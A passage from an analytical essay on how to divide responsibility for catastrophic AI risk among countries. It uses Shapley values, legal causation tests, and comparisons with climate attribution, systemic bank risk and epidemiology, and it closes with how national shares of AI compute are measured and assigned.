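This claim means that the risk hardly depends on how many countries are active. In the extreme case, *v*(A), *v*(B) and *v*(A and B) are all 20%. Both removal contributions are zero, as they were under the replacement baseline. The Shapley shares are 10 percentage points each, because the country counted first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing.

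Lawyers have long argued about this structure. In a standard case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, two campers each fail to put out a campfire. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge, which either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the usual legal test, a person caused the harm only if it would not have happened but for their act, so neither camper counts as a cause. American courts have held both liable anyway. In the economists' view, the test goes wrong because it counts only what each person adds after everyone else has acted, and each fire makes no difference only because the other is burning.

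Under one alternative, the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of acts sufficient for the harm. Each fire qualifies because it is sufficient by itself. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* compares the two approaches. Both consider the harm an injurer adds in each scenario, but the NESS test requires only one scenario in which the injurer makes the difference, while the Shapley value averages over all of them. Both also give injurers good incentives, essentially because the victim gets full compensation. After human extinction nobody would be left to compensate, so this argument for Shapley shares is much weaker here than in a lawsuit.

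The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, take a different route to a similar answer. They define an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six voters is decisive, so *N* = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter has 1/6. In the replacement case, one change is enough. If B stopped, the catastrophe would depend on A, so A's degree of responsibility is one half, and so is B's. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people hand out responsibility.

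The two halves add up to 1 here, but degrees of responsibility have no fixed total in general. Six voters who are each decisive, for example, have a total of 6. Ferey and Dehez quote a legal scholar's example in which 21 companies each expose a worker to 5 units of asbestos, and 100 units are enough to cause cancer. Every company can say that the worker would have become ill without it. The Shapley rule gives each company 1/21 of the harm. By Chockler and Halpern's definition, each has a degree of responsibility of one half, because it would become decisive if one other company dropped out. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

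A country can be right that stopping alone would not reduce the risk and still have a share of it, because the effect of stopping alone is a poor measure of that share. A government that really believes stopping alone would achieve nothing has a strong reason to seek an agreement, since both countries stopping would remove all 20 points.

In practice, each side usually claims only that the other would go ahead and be more reckless. If A's stand-alone risk stays at 6% and the joint risk at 20%, but B's stand-alone risk rises from 4% to 20%, A's removal contribution falls from 16 percentage points to zero and its Shapley share falls from 11 points to 3. If B's stand-alone risk is 24%, higher than the joint risk, A's removal contribution is minus 4 points, but its Shapley share is still 1 point because A would also be dangerous on its own. A can therefore shrink its share under either rule by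 persuading people that B alone would be very dangerous, and nobody can check B's stand-alone risk.

### A supplier nobody can do without

Now add a third country, C, which makes chips that both A and B need. C does no AI work itself. Without C the risk is zero whatever A and B do, and with C it is what it was before:

- A and C: 6%
- B and C: 4%
- all three: 20%
- every other combination: 0%

C adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 6 points when it comes second after A, 4 when it comes second after B, and all 20 in the two orders where it comes last. Its average over the six possible orders is 50/6, or about 8.3 points. The same calculation gives A about 6.3 and B about 5.3. C, the chip supplier, therefore has the largest share, at 42%, and A and B, which build the dangerous systems, divide the rest.

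C gets the largest share because it belongs to every dangerous combination. Ferey and Dehez have a similar case in which three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of chemicals into a salmon pond, and the fish die above 75 units. The 50-unit firm exceeds that threshold with either of the others, but the two smaller firms can't reach it together. The large firm's Shapley share is two thirds, and the others get one sixth each. The large firm would bear only 45% if shares were proportional to quantity.

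A supplier's share depends on how hard it is to replace. If either of two countries could supply the chips, each supplier's share falls to 2.5 points. If C can't make the chips without machines from a fourth country, the two suppliers' combined share rises.

| Suppliers | A | B | All suppliers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, indispensable | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Two, either of which would do | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
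| Two, both indispensable | 4.5 | 3.8 | 11.7 |

With two indispensable suppliers, countries that build no AI bear 58% of the risk. Adding more such suppliers to the calculation would shift still more of the risk away from the developers. A's share has dropped from 55% to 32% and then to 23%, although A has done nothing differently. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns about this kind of comparison, because a responsibility value calculated with Shapley's formula is relative to the other players in the same game and is not meant for comparing across models. A published figure of 32% for a country means little without the list of countries included in the calculation.

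Few people would say that C is the most to blame. Selling chips that hospitals and banks also use is harmless in itself, and the supplier may not know what a customer will train on them. The Delphi experts also gave low scores to suppliers of computing power. Saeri and colleagues add that holding developers mainly responsible fits product-liability law, which focuses on whoever is closest to the design choices.

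*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Shapley developed it to work out what a player can reasonably expect to gain from a game, not to measure guilt, and a monopoly supplier can expect to gain a lot. C's 8.3 points are better read as a sign of its leverage. If the aim is to reduce the risk, C is a good country to talk to, since it could remove all 20 points by refusing to sell. This assumes that A and B would not then learn to make their own chips. If they would, C was never indispensable and the risk function is wrong.

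*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticises using Shapley values directly to assign blame, because people who contribute more to a shared task can end up with more of the blame for its failure. This may not fit ordinary intuitions about responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected given what it knew before acting. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Countries at the AI frontier are in a similar position, because none of them knows whose system might fail. By this definition, a country whose systems turned out to be harmless could be as much to blame as the one that caused the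 disaster. What an actor *should* have known can count too, so a supplier would not greatly reduce its blame by deliberately not asking about its customers.

The shares can also reflect each country's conduct. Weighted Shapley values split each jointly produced risk in proportion to weights instead of equally, and Dehez and Ferey use them to combine causation with the degree of misconduct. If C has one fifth of the weight of A or B, its share drops from 8.3 points to about 2.6. The formula does not supply the weights, so choosing one fifth over one half needs a separate justification. Dehez and Ferey also show that any acceptable division of the damage implies a set of weights. If three governments agreed on a split, one could therefore work out how much fault they had implicitly assigned to each other.

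### What Shapley's rule assumes

Four conditions, or axioms, pin down the Shapley value. As Ferey and Dehez explain, no other rule meets all of them:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two countries that add the same risk in every combination get the same share.
- Null player: a country that never adds any risk gets zero.
- Additivity: if one risk is the sum of two others, a country's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two.

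Efficiency requires the race effect to be divided between individual countries. Someone who thinks the 10 points belong to the relationship between A and B could reasonably report "A 6, B 4, the rivalry 10" and leave the 10 undivided. That wouldn't help countries share a bill, but it may be a more honest description. It also draws attention to ways of reducing the 10 points, such as the trust-building and joint projects that Armstrong and colleagues suggest for reducing enmity.

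Symmetry is the easiest axiom to dispute. The risk function doesn't distinguish a country that started the race from one that joined because it felt threatened. Giving every possible order equal weight also ignores this difference, since the countries joined in only one order. If A started first, 14 points of risk could be attributed to B and only 6 to A. B would reply that A knew others would follow. The Shapley rule avoids this dispute by averaging over the orders, which is reasonable when countries disagree about who started the race but less so when they agree.

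The null-player condition is hard to fault as a statement about causes, but it assigns no share of the risk to a rich country with no AI industry, even if that country could easily pay for safety research. Anyone who thinks such a country should pay needs a principle other than contribution.

Additivity is a more technical condition, and Ferey and Dehez admit that it is harder to interpret than the others. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proves that replacing additivity with strong positivity gives the same value, so a sceptic can do without additivity. Roughly, strong positivity requires that if a country adds at least as much risk to every combination of other countries in one situation as in another, its share in the first situation can't be lower.

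Additivity is also what makes the rule practical when there are several pathways to catastrophe. Suppose the 20% consists of loss of control and war:

| | A alone | B alone | Both | A's Shapley share | B's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| War | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 9 |

One team of experts can estimate the first row and another the second, and the shares will add up to the result from the combined risk function. Ferey and Dehez make the same point about a court that deals with two polluted fish farms in one case or in two. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this additivity to break up complicated risk measures when dividing the risk of an extreme event among the individual actions of many interacting agents.

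Splitting the race effect in proportion to stand-alone risk doesn't work for war, because neither country has any stand-alone risk of war. Even Shapley shares add up correctly only if no disaster appears in both rows.

### How much the 20% matters

People disagree most about the joint risk, which is the risk with both countries active. The next table varies it and keeps the stand-alone risks at 6% and 4%.

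| Risk with both active | Race effect | Shapley, A and B | A by stand-alone | A by Shapley | A by removal | A by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 7 and 5 | 50% | 58% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% | 10 | 11 and 9 | 30% | 55% | 80% | 83% |
| 40% | 30 | 21 and 19 | 15% | 52.5% | 90% | 83% |

A's Shapley share barely changes, while the risk more than triples. The stand-alone and removal figures diverge, from 50% and 67% to 15% and 90%, so the choice of rule matters more when the race is more dangerous. The compute share doesn't change.

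With two countries, the gap between their Shapley shares in points always equals the gap between their stand-alone risks, here 2 points. A bigger race effect adds the same amount to both shares, which moves the split closer to 50:50. If most of the danger comes from the rivalry, the Shapley rule therefore divides the blame about equally between the two countries, however careless one of them is.

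The stand-alone risk estimates affect the split more. If A alone would create a 12% risk instead of 6%, with the other figures unchanged, its Shapley share rises from 55% to 70%. Estimating A's stand-alone risk requires imagining its AI industry with no foreign competitor, including how fast its companies would move and how much they would spend on safety.

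## How climate science, banking and epidemiology divide shared harm

Climate scientists, bank economists and epidemiologists also divide harm that several parties cause together. They use much the same arithmetic as the last section. Mostly, they calculate how much the harm would fall without one party, or average the harm each party adds over every order in which the parties could be added. But they can check parts of their answers against events.

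### Warming, country by country

During the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, Brazil submitted *Proposed Elements of a Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention* (1997), which negotiators know as the Brazilian Proposal. It called for industrialised countries to bring their combined annual greenhouse gas emissions 30% below the 1990 level by 2020, and to share the cut in proportion to how much each had warmed the planet.

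The calculation starts with each country's yearly emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. It then allows for decay, since 80% of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 would still be in the air in 2020, but only 8% of the methane. It converts the gases into a common unit of heating, counting methane 58 times as much as carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide 206 times as much. The total heating over the years is proportional to the rise in temperature, and each country's share of the cut equals its share of that rise.

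Brazil could have used annual emissions, which are much simpler, but they don't measure a country's contribution to warming. Kuwait's burning oil wells, for example, produced enormous emissions for a short time but had a negligible effect on the climate. The choice of measure also affects who owes what. In a forecast from the 1990s, developing countries' annual emissions would equal those of industrialised countries by 2037, but their contribution to warming would not catch up until 2147.

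In 1997, estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Brazil argued that this uncertainty did not affect countries' relative contributions, because a more sensitive climate scales up every country's contribution by the same factor. Likewise, uncertainty about the size of AI risk does not affect countries' shares of it as long as the total risk is low.

Brazil also warned that countries would favour whichever indicator made them look best, such as emissions per person or per unit of national income. Its own plan would have benefited Brazil. As a developing country, it would have had no target to meet and could have drawn on a fund paid for by industrialised countries that missed theirs.

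The Kyoto conference did not adopt Brazil's method but asked the climate treaty's scientific advisers to examine it (SBSTA, *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil*, 1998). A research programme on air pollution and climate change also studied the proposal, and edie reported the result under the headline *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries' contribution to CO2 increases*. A simple model that everyone can follow may therefore still favour some countries over others.

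### The same emissions, different shares

In *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions*, Skeie, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2017) found that different reasonable methods rank countries differently by their contribution to global warming. They concluded that no single estimate of a country's contribution is correct, and that researchers should publish a range of results.

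One of these choices is which country to assign emissions to. IOP Publishing's *Simple climate change contribution measure remains elusive* lists the country where the emissions occur, the country that extracted the fuel, and the country that consumes the products. An AI model could likewise count towards the country where it was trained, the country that supplied the chips, or the country whose people use it.

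A country's share of historical warming also depends on who governed the territory when the emissions occurred. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* transfers emissions under colonial rule to the ruling power, which raises the United Kingdom's share from 3.0% to 5.1% and the Netherlands' from 0.5% to 1.4%. India's total falls by 15%. Assigning a British laboratory with an American owner to one country or the other raises a similar problem, and the choice could change a small country's share by a similar proportion.

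A country's share of emissions also depends on the start date, which gases are counted, whether land use is included, and any allowances for basic needs or for the poorer technology of earlier decades. Scientists can measure emissions in tonnes, but the developed countries' share of the cumulative total still varies with these choices and can be as high as 80%, according to *Countries' contributions to climate change*.

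### From warming to money

*Apportioning responsibility for heat driven loss and damage* describes a three-part framework that the climate scientists Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin use to link one country's emissions to economic gains and losses in others. They run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then run it again for each of 174 countries with that country's emissions left out from 1990 on. They use the difference in global temperature to estimate the temperature change in every other country. Finally, they use the past relationship between temperature and economic growth to estimate what each country gained or lost.

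These climate estimates are removal contributions, measured in dollars. Between 1990 and 2014, American emissions accounted for 16.5% of the world's losses from warming and Chinese emissions for 15.8%. No other country's share reached 10%. Counting emissions by consumption instead of territory raises the damage attributed to the United States by 1.5%, lowers China's by 9%, and raises some European countries' by 10–20%. Starting the count in 1960 instead of 1990 raises the figures for many European countries by more than 400%, but those for developing countries only modestly.

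Warming also helps cold countries, so American emissions produced gains in places like Canada and Russia. Callahan and Mankin don't subtract these gains from the losses, because a gain in Canada doesn't compensate anyone in the tropics. The case for subtracting is better with extinction risk, because any reduction from a country's safety research protects the same people its models endanger.

The uncertainty is large, and the study carries it through every step. It generates two million possible values for each pair of countries and each year, and counts a loss only if the results with and without the emitter are statistically distinguishable. In the worst-hit countries, most of the uncertainty is about how global warming turns into local warming. Small differences in emissions can lead to large differences in attributed losses. Pakistan emitted an average of 35 million tonnes of carbon a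 year and Bolivia 32 million, yet the method ties Pakistan to $130 billion of losses and Bolivia to none, though Bolivia may have contributed to losses that the test could not detect.

Later work moves from countries to companies. Callahan and Mankin (2024), in *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability*, link fossil fuel firms' emissions to specific damages and argue that the scientific case for climate liability is closed. The legal and political case is separate. According to the preprint on heat-driven losses, a country's average temperature may be a poor guide to short spells of extreme heat or to damage in one region. The last step, from cause to harm, is therefore the hardest, even with measured emissions and a physical model.

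### Systemic risk, bank by bank

Regulators want to know in advance which financial institutions would cause wider harm if they failed. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail, correctly judging that other banks would be fine. In September 2008 the American authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its failure would damage the wider economy. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), all at the Bank for International Settlements, used the Shapley value to divide the risk of the whole financial system among its members.

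They needed a risk function, as anyone dividing AI risk would, but they did not have to guess its values one at a time. In their model, the value of institution *i*'s assets is

*V*ᵢ = ρᵢ*M* + √(1 − ρᵢ²) · *Z*ᵢ

where *M* is a shock that hits every institution, *Z*ᵢ is a shock that hits only this one, and ρᵢ is how exposed it is to the common shock. The institution fails if *V*ᵢ drops below a threshold, which they set to match its probability of default. Each failure costs 55% of the institution's liabilities. Simulating this many times gives the spread of total losses, and they measure the system's risk by the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases. The same simulation works for any subset of institutions. With 20 institutions there are about a million subsets, and the model supplies a value for all of them from three numbers per institution: its size, its probability of default and its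 exposure.

In these calculations, an institution's share of the risk rises faster than its size. In one hypothetical system of ten institutions, the largest is about five times the size of the smallest but has nearly ten times the share. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, prove that this holds generally if all else is equal. Dividing risk in proportion to size would therefore understate the share of the biggest banks. It is unknown whether dividing AI risk in proportion to compute would also understate the share of the countries with the most compute, because the proof depends on how bank losses add up.

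But all else is seldom equal. The 2009 article also applies the method to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. The institution with the fourth-largest share of the risk was one of the smallest and the least exposed to common shocks, but its probability of default was relatively high. None of these three measures alone could adequately replace the full calculation. This is the best evidence from outside AI against dividing a joint risk according to a single measured input.

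The default probabilities came from share prices, and Tarashev and colleagues warn that market prices tend to be especially high while financial dangers build up. The AI industry could have the same problem, because years of growth without a disaster would make its leading companies look safe to investors regardless of the actual danger.

People who agree to use the Shapley value can still get opposite answers, depending on how they apply it. In *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010) compare two approaches. The "contribution" approach measures how much an institution adds to the risk of every possible group. The "participation" approach measures how much the institution itself is likely to lose when the whole system is in crisis. Their example has five small banks, each with 7% of the system, and five larger ones, each with 13%, and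 measures risk by the loss that the system exceeds only once in a thousand cases.

| How closely the banks' fortunes move together | Small banks' share, by contribution | Small banks' share, by participation |
|---|---|---|
| Less closely | 34% | 0% |
| More closely | 28% | 100% |

The jump from 0% to 100% is correct, though it looks absurd. The crisis loss is 14.3 cents per dollar in the first case, exactly what two larger banks would lose if they failed, and 15.4 cents in the second, exactly what four small banks would lose. A modest change in how the banks move together changes which banks fail in the crisis but hardly affects the contributions.

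The economists recommend using contribution to set rules and participation to price insurance. People could easily confuse the two measures after an AI disaster. The country whose system caused the disaster would have participated in it, but might have contributed less to the risk than a rival that had set the pace of AI development for years.

### Why regulators chose a points system

The people who write the rules for banks did not adopt the Shapley value. Under the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the international standard, supervisors score the biggest banks in five categories, each worth 20% of the total:

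- size
- activity across borders
- interconnectedness with other financial institutions
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace the bank's services
- complexity

The categories contain 13 indicators in total. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in the sample, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points out of 10,000. Banks that score above 130 must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises with each further 100 points. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between governments, publishes the resulting list. The FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) has 29 banks. Two moved up a step that year and one moved down.

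The Basel Committee preferred indicators because they are relatively simple, cover many aspects of a bank's importance and are more robust than the available models. Outsiders can also reproduce the scores from published data, and a bank can work out how to lower its own. But in the cover note to the original rules, *Global systemically important banks* (2011), the committee described the indicators as proxies and said that identifying systemic importance was at an early stage of development.

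Equal weights did not give the categories equal influence on banks' scores. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that the substitutability category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody more than intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. An AI index that gave compute, research and deployment a third of the weight each would probably have a similar problem.

Scores based on shares have another flaw, which banks pointed out in 2011. If every bank shrinks by half, no bank's share changes, so none gets credit for becoming less dangerous. The Basel Committee responded by fixing the totals used to calculate shares for three years at a time. A country's share of world compute has the same flaw. If the United States and China both halved their compute, each would still have the same share of their combined total.

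The bank scores are of limited use for AI. They measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, and the committee deliberately left out how likely the failure is. Some commenters wanted indicators that reflected a bank's riskiness, but the committee refused. Extinction would do the same damage whichever country caused it, so countries differ only in how likely they are to cause it.

### Disease, cause by cause

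Epidemiologists call the share of cases that would not have happened without some exposure its attributable fraction. For people who all have the exposure, it is

(risk with the exposure − risk without it) / risk with the exposure

For a whole population, in which a proportion *p* of people have the exposure and it multiplies their risk by *R*, the fraction is

*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of a disease by 10. If 20% of people smoke, smoking accounts for 64% of the cases. If 5% smoke, it accounts for 31%, even though smoking is just as dangerous for each smoker. For the same reason, a model that is dangerous when misused would account for more of the misuse risk if more people had access to it.

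The fractions for several causes can add up to far more than 100%. Here is an invented example for workers who smoke and breathe in asbestos dust.

| Exposure | Risk of disease |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Asbestos only | 5% |
| Smoking only | 10% |
| Both | 50% |

If the workers had not smoked, their risk would have been 5%, so smoking accounts for 90% of their actual risk. If they had not breathed in asbestos, their risk would have been 10%, so asbestos accounts for 80%. Removal contributions can add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 170% because many of the cases needed both causes. A health officer who can fund only one programme can see from these fractions that removing either exposure would prevent most of the disease.

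In 1995, the epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller suggested dividing the cases by averaging over the orders in which one could remove the causes. Removing smoking first would prevent 90% of cases, and then removing asbestos would prevent a further 8%. Removing asbestos first would prevent 80%, and then removing smoking would prevent a further 18%. On average, smoking accounts for 54% and asbestos for 44%. This is the same calculation as the Shapley share, except that 2% of cases are assigned to neither cause, because one worker in a hundred would have fallen ill anyway.

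AI risk has a similar remainder. The examples in the last section put the risk at zero when no country is active. That holds for loss of control but not for misuse or war, since people could make a pathogen or start a nuclear war without AI. If the chance of a man-made pandemic is 2% without AI and 5% with it, countries' AI activities account for only 3 of the 5 percentage points.

Attributable fractions can also miss causes that only bring harm forward. Suppose an exposure makes people ill at 60 who would otherwise have become ill at 70. A study that counts cases up to age 80 will find the same number among exposed and unexposed people, and so put the attributable fraction at zero. Similarly, a country that speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI by ten years could have a large measured contribution to harm over a decade but none over a century.

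### What carries over to AI

The arithmetic is the same in every field, but the evidence behind it is not.

| | Observed harm | Measured dose | Tested link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Warming and its losses | Tonnes of each gas | Climate models, checked against past temperatures |
| Banking | Failures and crises | Size, default probability, shared exposure | Models of joint failure, which are contested |
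| Epidemiology | Recorded cases | Amount and length of exposure | Comparisons of exposed and unexposed people |
| AI extinction | None | No agreed unit | None |

Climate scientists have only one planet to study, but they can test a model against physical laws and a long temperature record before using it to simulate a world without American emissions. Nobody has an equivalent model of a world without American AI, and that lack is a bigger obstacle to attributing AI risk than having only one world to study.

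Methods that rely on past cases, such as the epidemiologists' multiplier *R* and the climate scientists' significance test, therefore don't work for catastrophic AI risk. The Brazilian conversion of gases into one unit doesn't work either, because nobody knows how many published papers are as dangerous as a given amount of compute. Any weights in an AI index are conventions, like the 20% weight of each category in the bank score.

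The averaging method carries over to AI risk because it needs only a risk function. The bank economists' approach also shows how to reduce the number of estimates experts must give. If extra risk is assumed to arise only between pairs of countries, ten countries require 10 stand-alone risks and 45 pair effects, or 55 numbers instead of 1,023. Experts could debate each of the 55, which they could not do with a thousand. The assumption fails when the risk depends on three countries jointly, as when two rivals both rely on a third for chips.

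A bank regulator with rival models can give each one a weight and average their Shapley shares. Tarashev and colleagues explain that this gives the same result as averaging the models first. Suppose one team of experts uses the risk function from the last section, which gives A 11 points and B 9. A second team estimates the risk at 2% from A alone, 6% from B alone and 10% from both together, which gives A 3 points and B 7. With equal weights, A gets 7 points and B gets 8, so A's share is 47% of the total.

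Averaging the teams' absolute risk estimates works less well when people disagree about the total as much as they do about AI. If the second team's three numbers were all a hundred times smaller, A's share of the total would return to about 55%, because the more pessimistic team's estimates would almost entirely determine the average. Averaging the percentages instead gives each team equal influence and puts A's share at 42.5%, but the results no longer come from any single risk function. Whoever publishes the average should say which method they used. Bankers can at least weight models by how well each has predicted losses, whereas models of AI extinction have no record.

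Skeie and colleagues advise publishing a spectrum of results for climate, and this suits AI even better because the plausible range is wider. Tarashev and colleagues advise policymakers against relying on exact figures and suggest sorting banks into a few broad groups. For countries, a statement such as "between a quarter and a half of the risk" would be about as precise as the evidence supports, and sometimes more precise.

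Some of the most useful ideas to borrow from these fields are procedural rules. Under the Basel Committee's standard, a supervisor who changes a score by judgment has to document the reasons. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse holds for foreign supervisors. If this rule were applied to AI, the United States and China would each need better evidence to lower their own share or raise the other's than to do the opposite. The rule needs no data on past catastrophes, and it addresses Brazil's complaint that every country prefers the indicator that makes it look best.

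## Measuring compute and deciding whose it is

AI has no unit of risk comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, so compute is the usual substitute. The most quoted estimate is that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) calculated those shares from a sample covering only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

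Compute is a practical place to start. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that chips are countable, that large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, and that a handful of companies dominate key steps in making chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to track because they are much easier to copy. Compute is also somewhat related to danger, because the general performance of large AI models improves predictably as developers use more compute.

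### What compute leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a median factor of about 16 a year and a mean factor of close to 60. Both figures may be too high, because the post leaves out proprietary models whose training compute isn't public. But even at a factor of 16, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's model from a year ago. Some Chinese companies are at least that far behind in compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one recent year than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A country's share of compute may therefore understate what its developers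 can build.

Some of the compute in national totals is not running yet. Epoch AI counts most chips when the vendor delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers, and it can then take weeks or months before they are running in a data centre. Running chips also fall short of their advertised speed. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40% of it on average.

Chips fall short of their theoretical speed by different amounts, which distorts comparisons between countries. Pilz and colleagues warn that systems built on Chinese chips may not reach their theoretical speed, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the raw computing power of Nvidia's H100 but runs some trained models about as well because its memory is fast. A count of raw operations therefore probably overstates how much training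 China can do on its own chips and understates how many AI systems it can run on H20s.

Most AI compute also does work that adds little to catastrophic risk. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

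| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the total. OpenAI used about half of its share to serve its products to around a billion users.

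Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, and its frontier laboratory uses less than a third of them. The rest serve cloud customers and Google's other products, including its advertising systems. Advertising systems have almost nothing to do with loss of control or misuse, though they may well contribute to gradual loss of human influence. Owners could switch their chips to other work, so a country's total compute is a better measure of what it could do than of what it is doing.

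### The latest shares and their error

Pilz and colleagues looked for systems that, when they opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. Their search ended in early 2025. They found 43% of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's and less than 4% of the chips Google makes for itself. They still consider the country shares reliable, because an outside estimate of China's total suggests that they found a similar fraction of Chinese and American capacity.

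Small differences in coverage would matter a lot, however. If the sample contained 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63% for the United States and 25% for China. If the American and Chinese coverage were swapped, they would be about 84% and 8%. These are extreme cases, but a single system can also change the shares. In March 2025 the largest cluster in the sample, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had slightly more computing power than all the Chinese systems in it combined. Without Colossus, the American share would have been about 70% and the Chinese share about 19%.

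The choice of unit also changes the result. The American systems were 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones in the 16-bit arithmetic that Pilz and colleagues use for their shares, and 7.7 times as powerful in H100-equivalents, which use a chip's speed in a newer 8-bit format if it has one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* notes that China's share of the chips in Epoch AI's ownership data is about 11% when measured by electrical power in gigawatts. Its share of their computing power is only about 5%.

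The newest national shares, from October 2026, are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. These figures come from customs records and domestic production data, whereas the older 15% figure for China came from a list of known clusters, so the difference doesn't show that China has fallen behind.

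Customs records can also mislead, because they count chips that a country imports and then re-exports. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, the biggest importers of processor chips of all kinds in 2023 were Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and South Korea, and Hong Kong came first because it re-exports so much. Anyone calculating national shares from these records has to work out where the chips went next.

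ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a more independent check. It adds up the chips available to China, including rented and smuggled ones, and puts the total at about an eighth of world compute. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from what Chinese companies seem to need and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the first estimate. The two analysts did not compare their work until they had finished, though the second admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

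Few other checks are as independent, because many published comparisons reuse Epoch AI's data, and three of the four main contributors to the 2025 study worked there. If six reports all put the United States' share of compute at about three quarters, they may all be repeating the same estimate.

### Four ways to assign a data centre

One can assign a data centre to the country where it stands, the country of the company that owns it, the country of whoever uses it, or the countries that made its chips.

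| Chips counted by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where they stand | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owns them | 71%, counting only five companies | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Who uses them | About 30%, counting only five developers | About an eighth, with rented and smuggled chips |
| Who designed them | Over 60%, counting only Nvidia | A small share, mostly Huawei's |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a related Epoch AI analysis. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Nvidia's share comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

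The four methods can attribute a single data centre in four different ways. Gulf states are courting AI developers with energy and capital, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, about 0.5% of the world total. Nvidia designed the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them using circuit-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. An Indian firm rents the whole site to train a model.

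Counting by location assigns all 100,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates. That could move a small country a long way up the rankings, since Pilz and colleagues found the equivalent of only 50,000 H100s in the European Union. Counting by ownership assigns them to the United States, whose share would rise by only half a percentage point, and counting by use assigns them to India.

Assigning compute to the countries that help make the chips gives no single answer. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, so Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States could each claim that the site would not exist without them. Crediting each in full would count the chips three times, and the Shapley rule can give an irreplaceable supplier the largest share. The supply chain also has no obvious cutoff, since ETO's *Five quick takeaways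 on the chip supply chain* mentions 274 companies in North America, Europe and East Asia.

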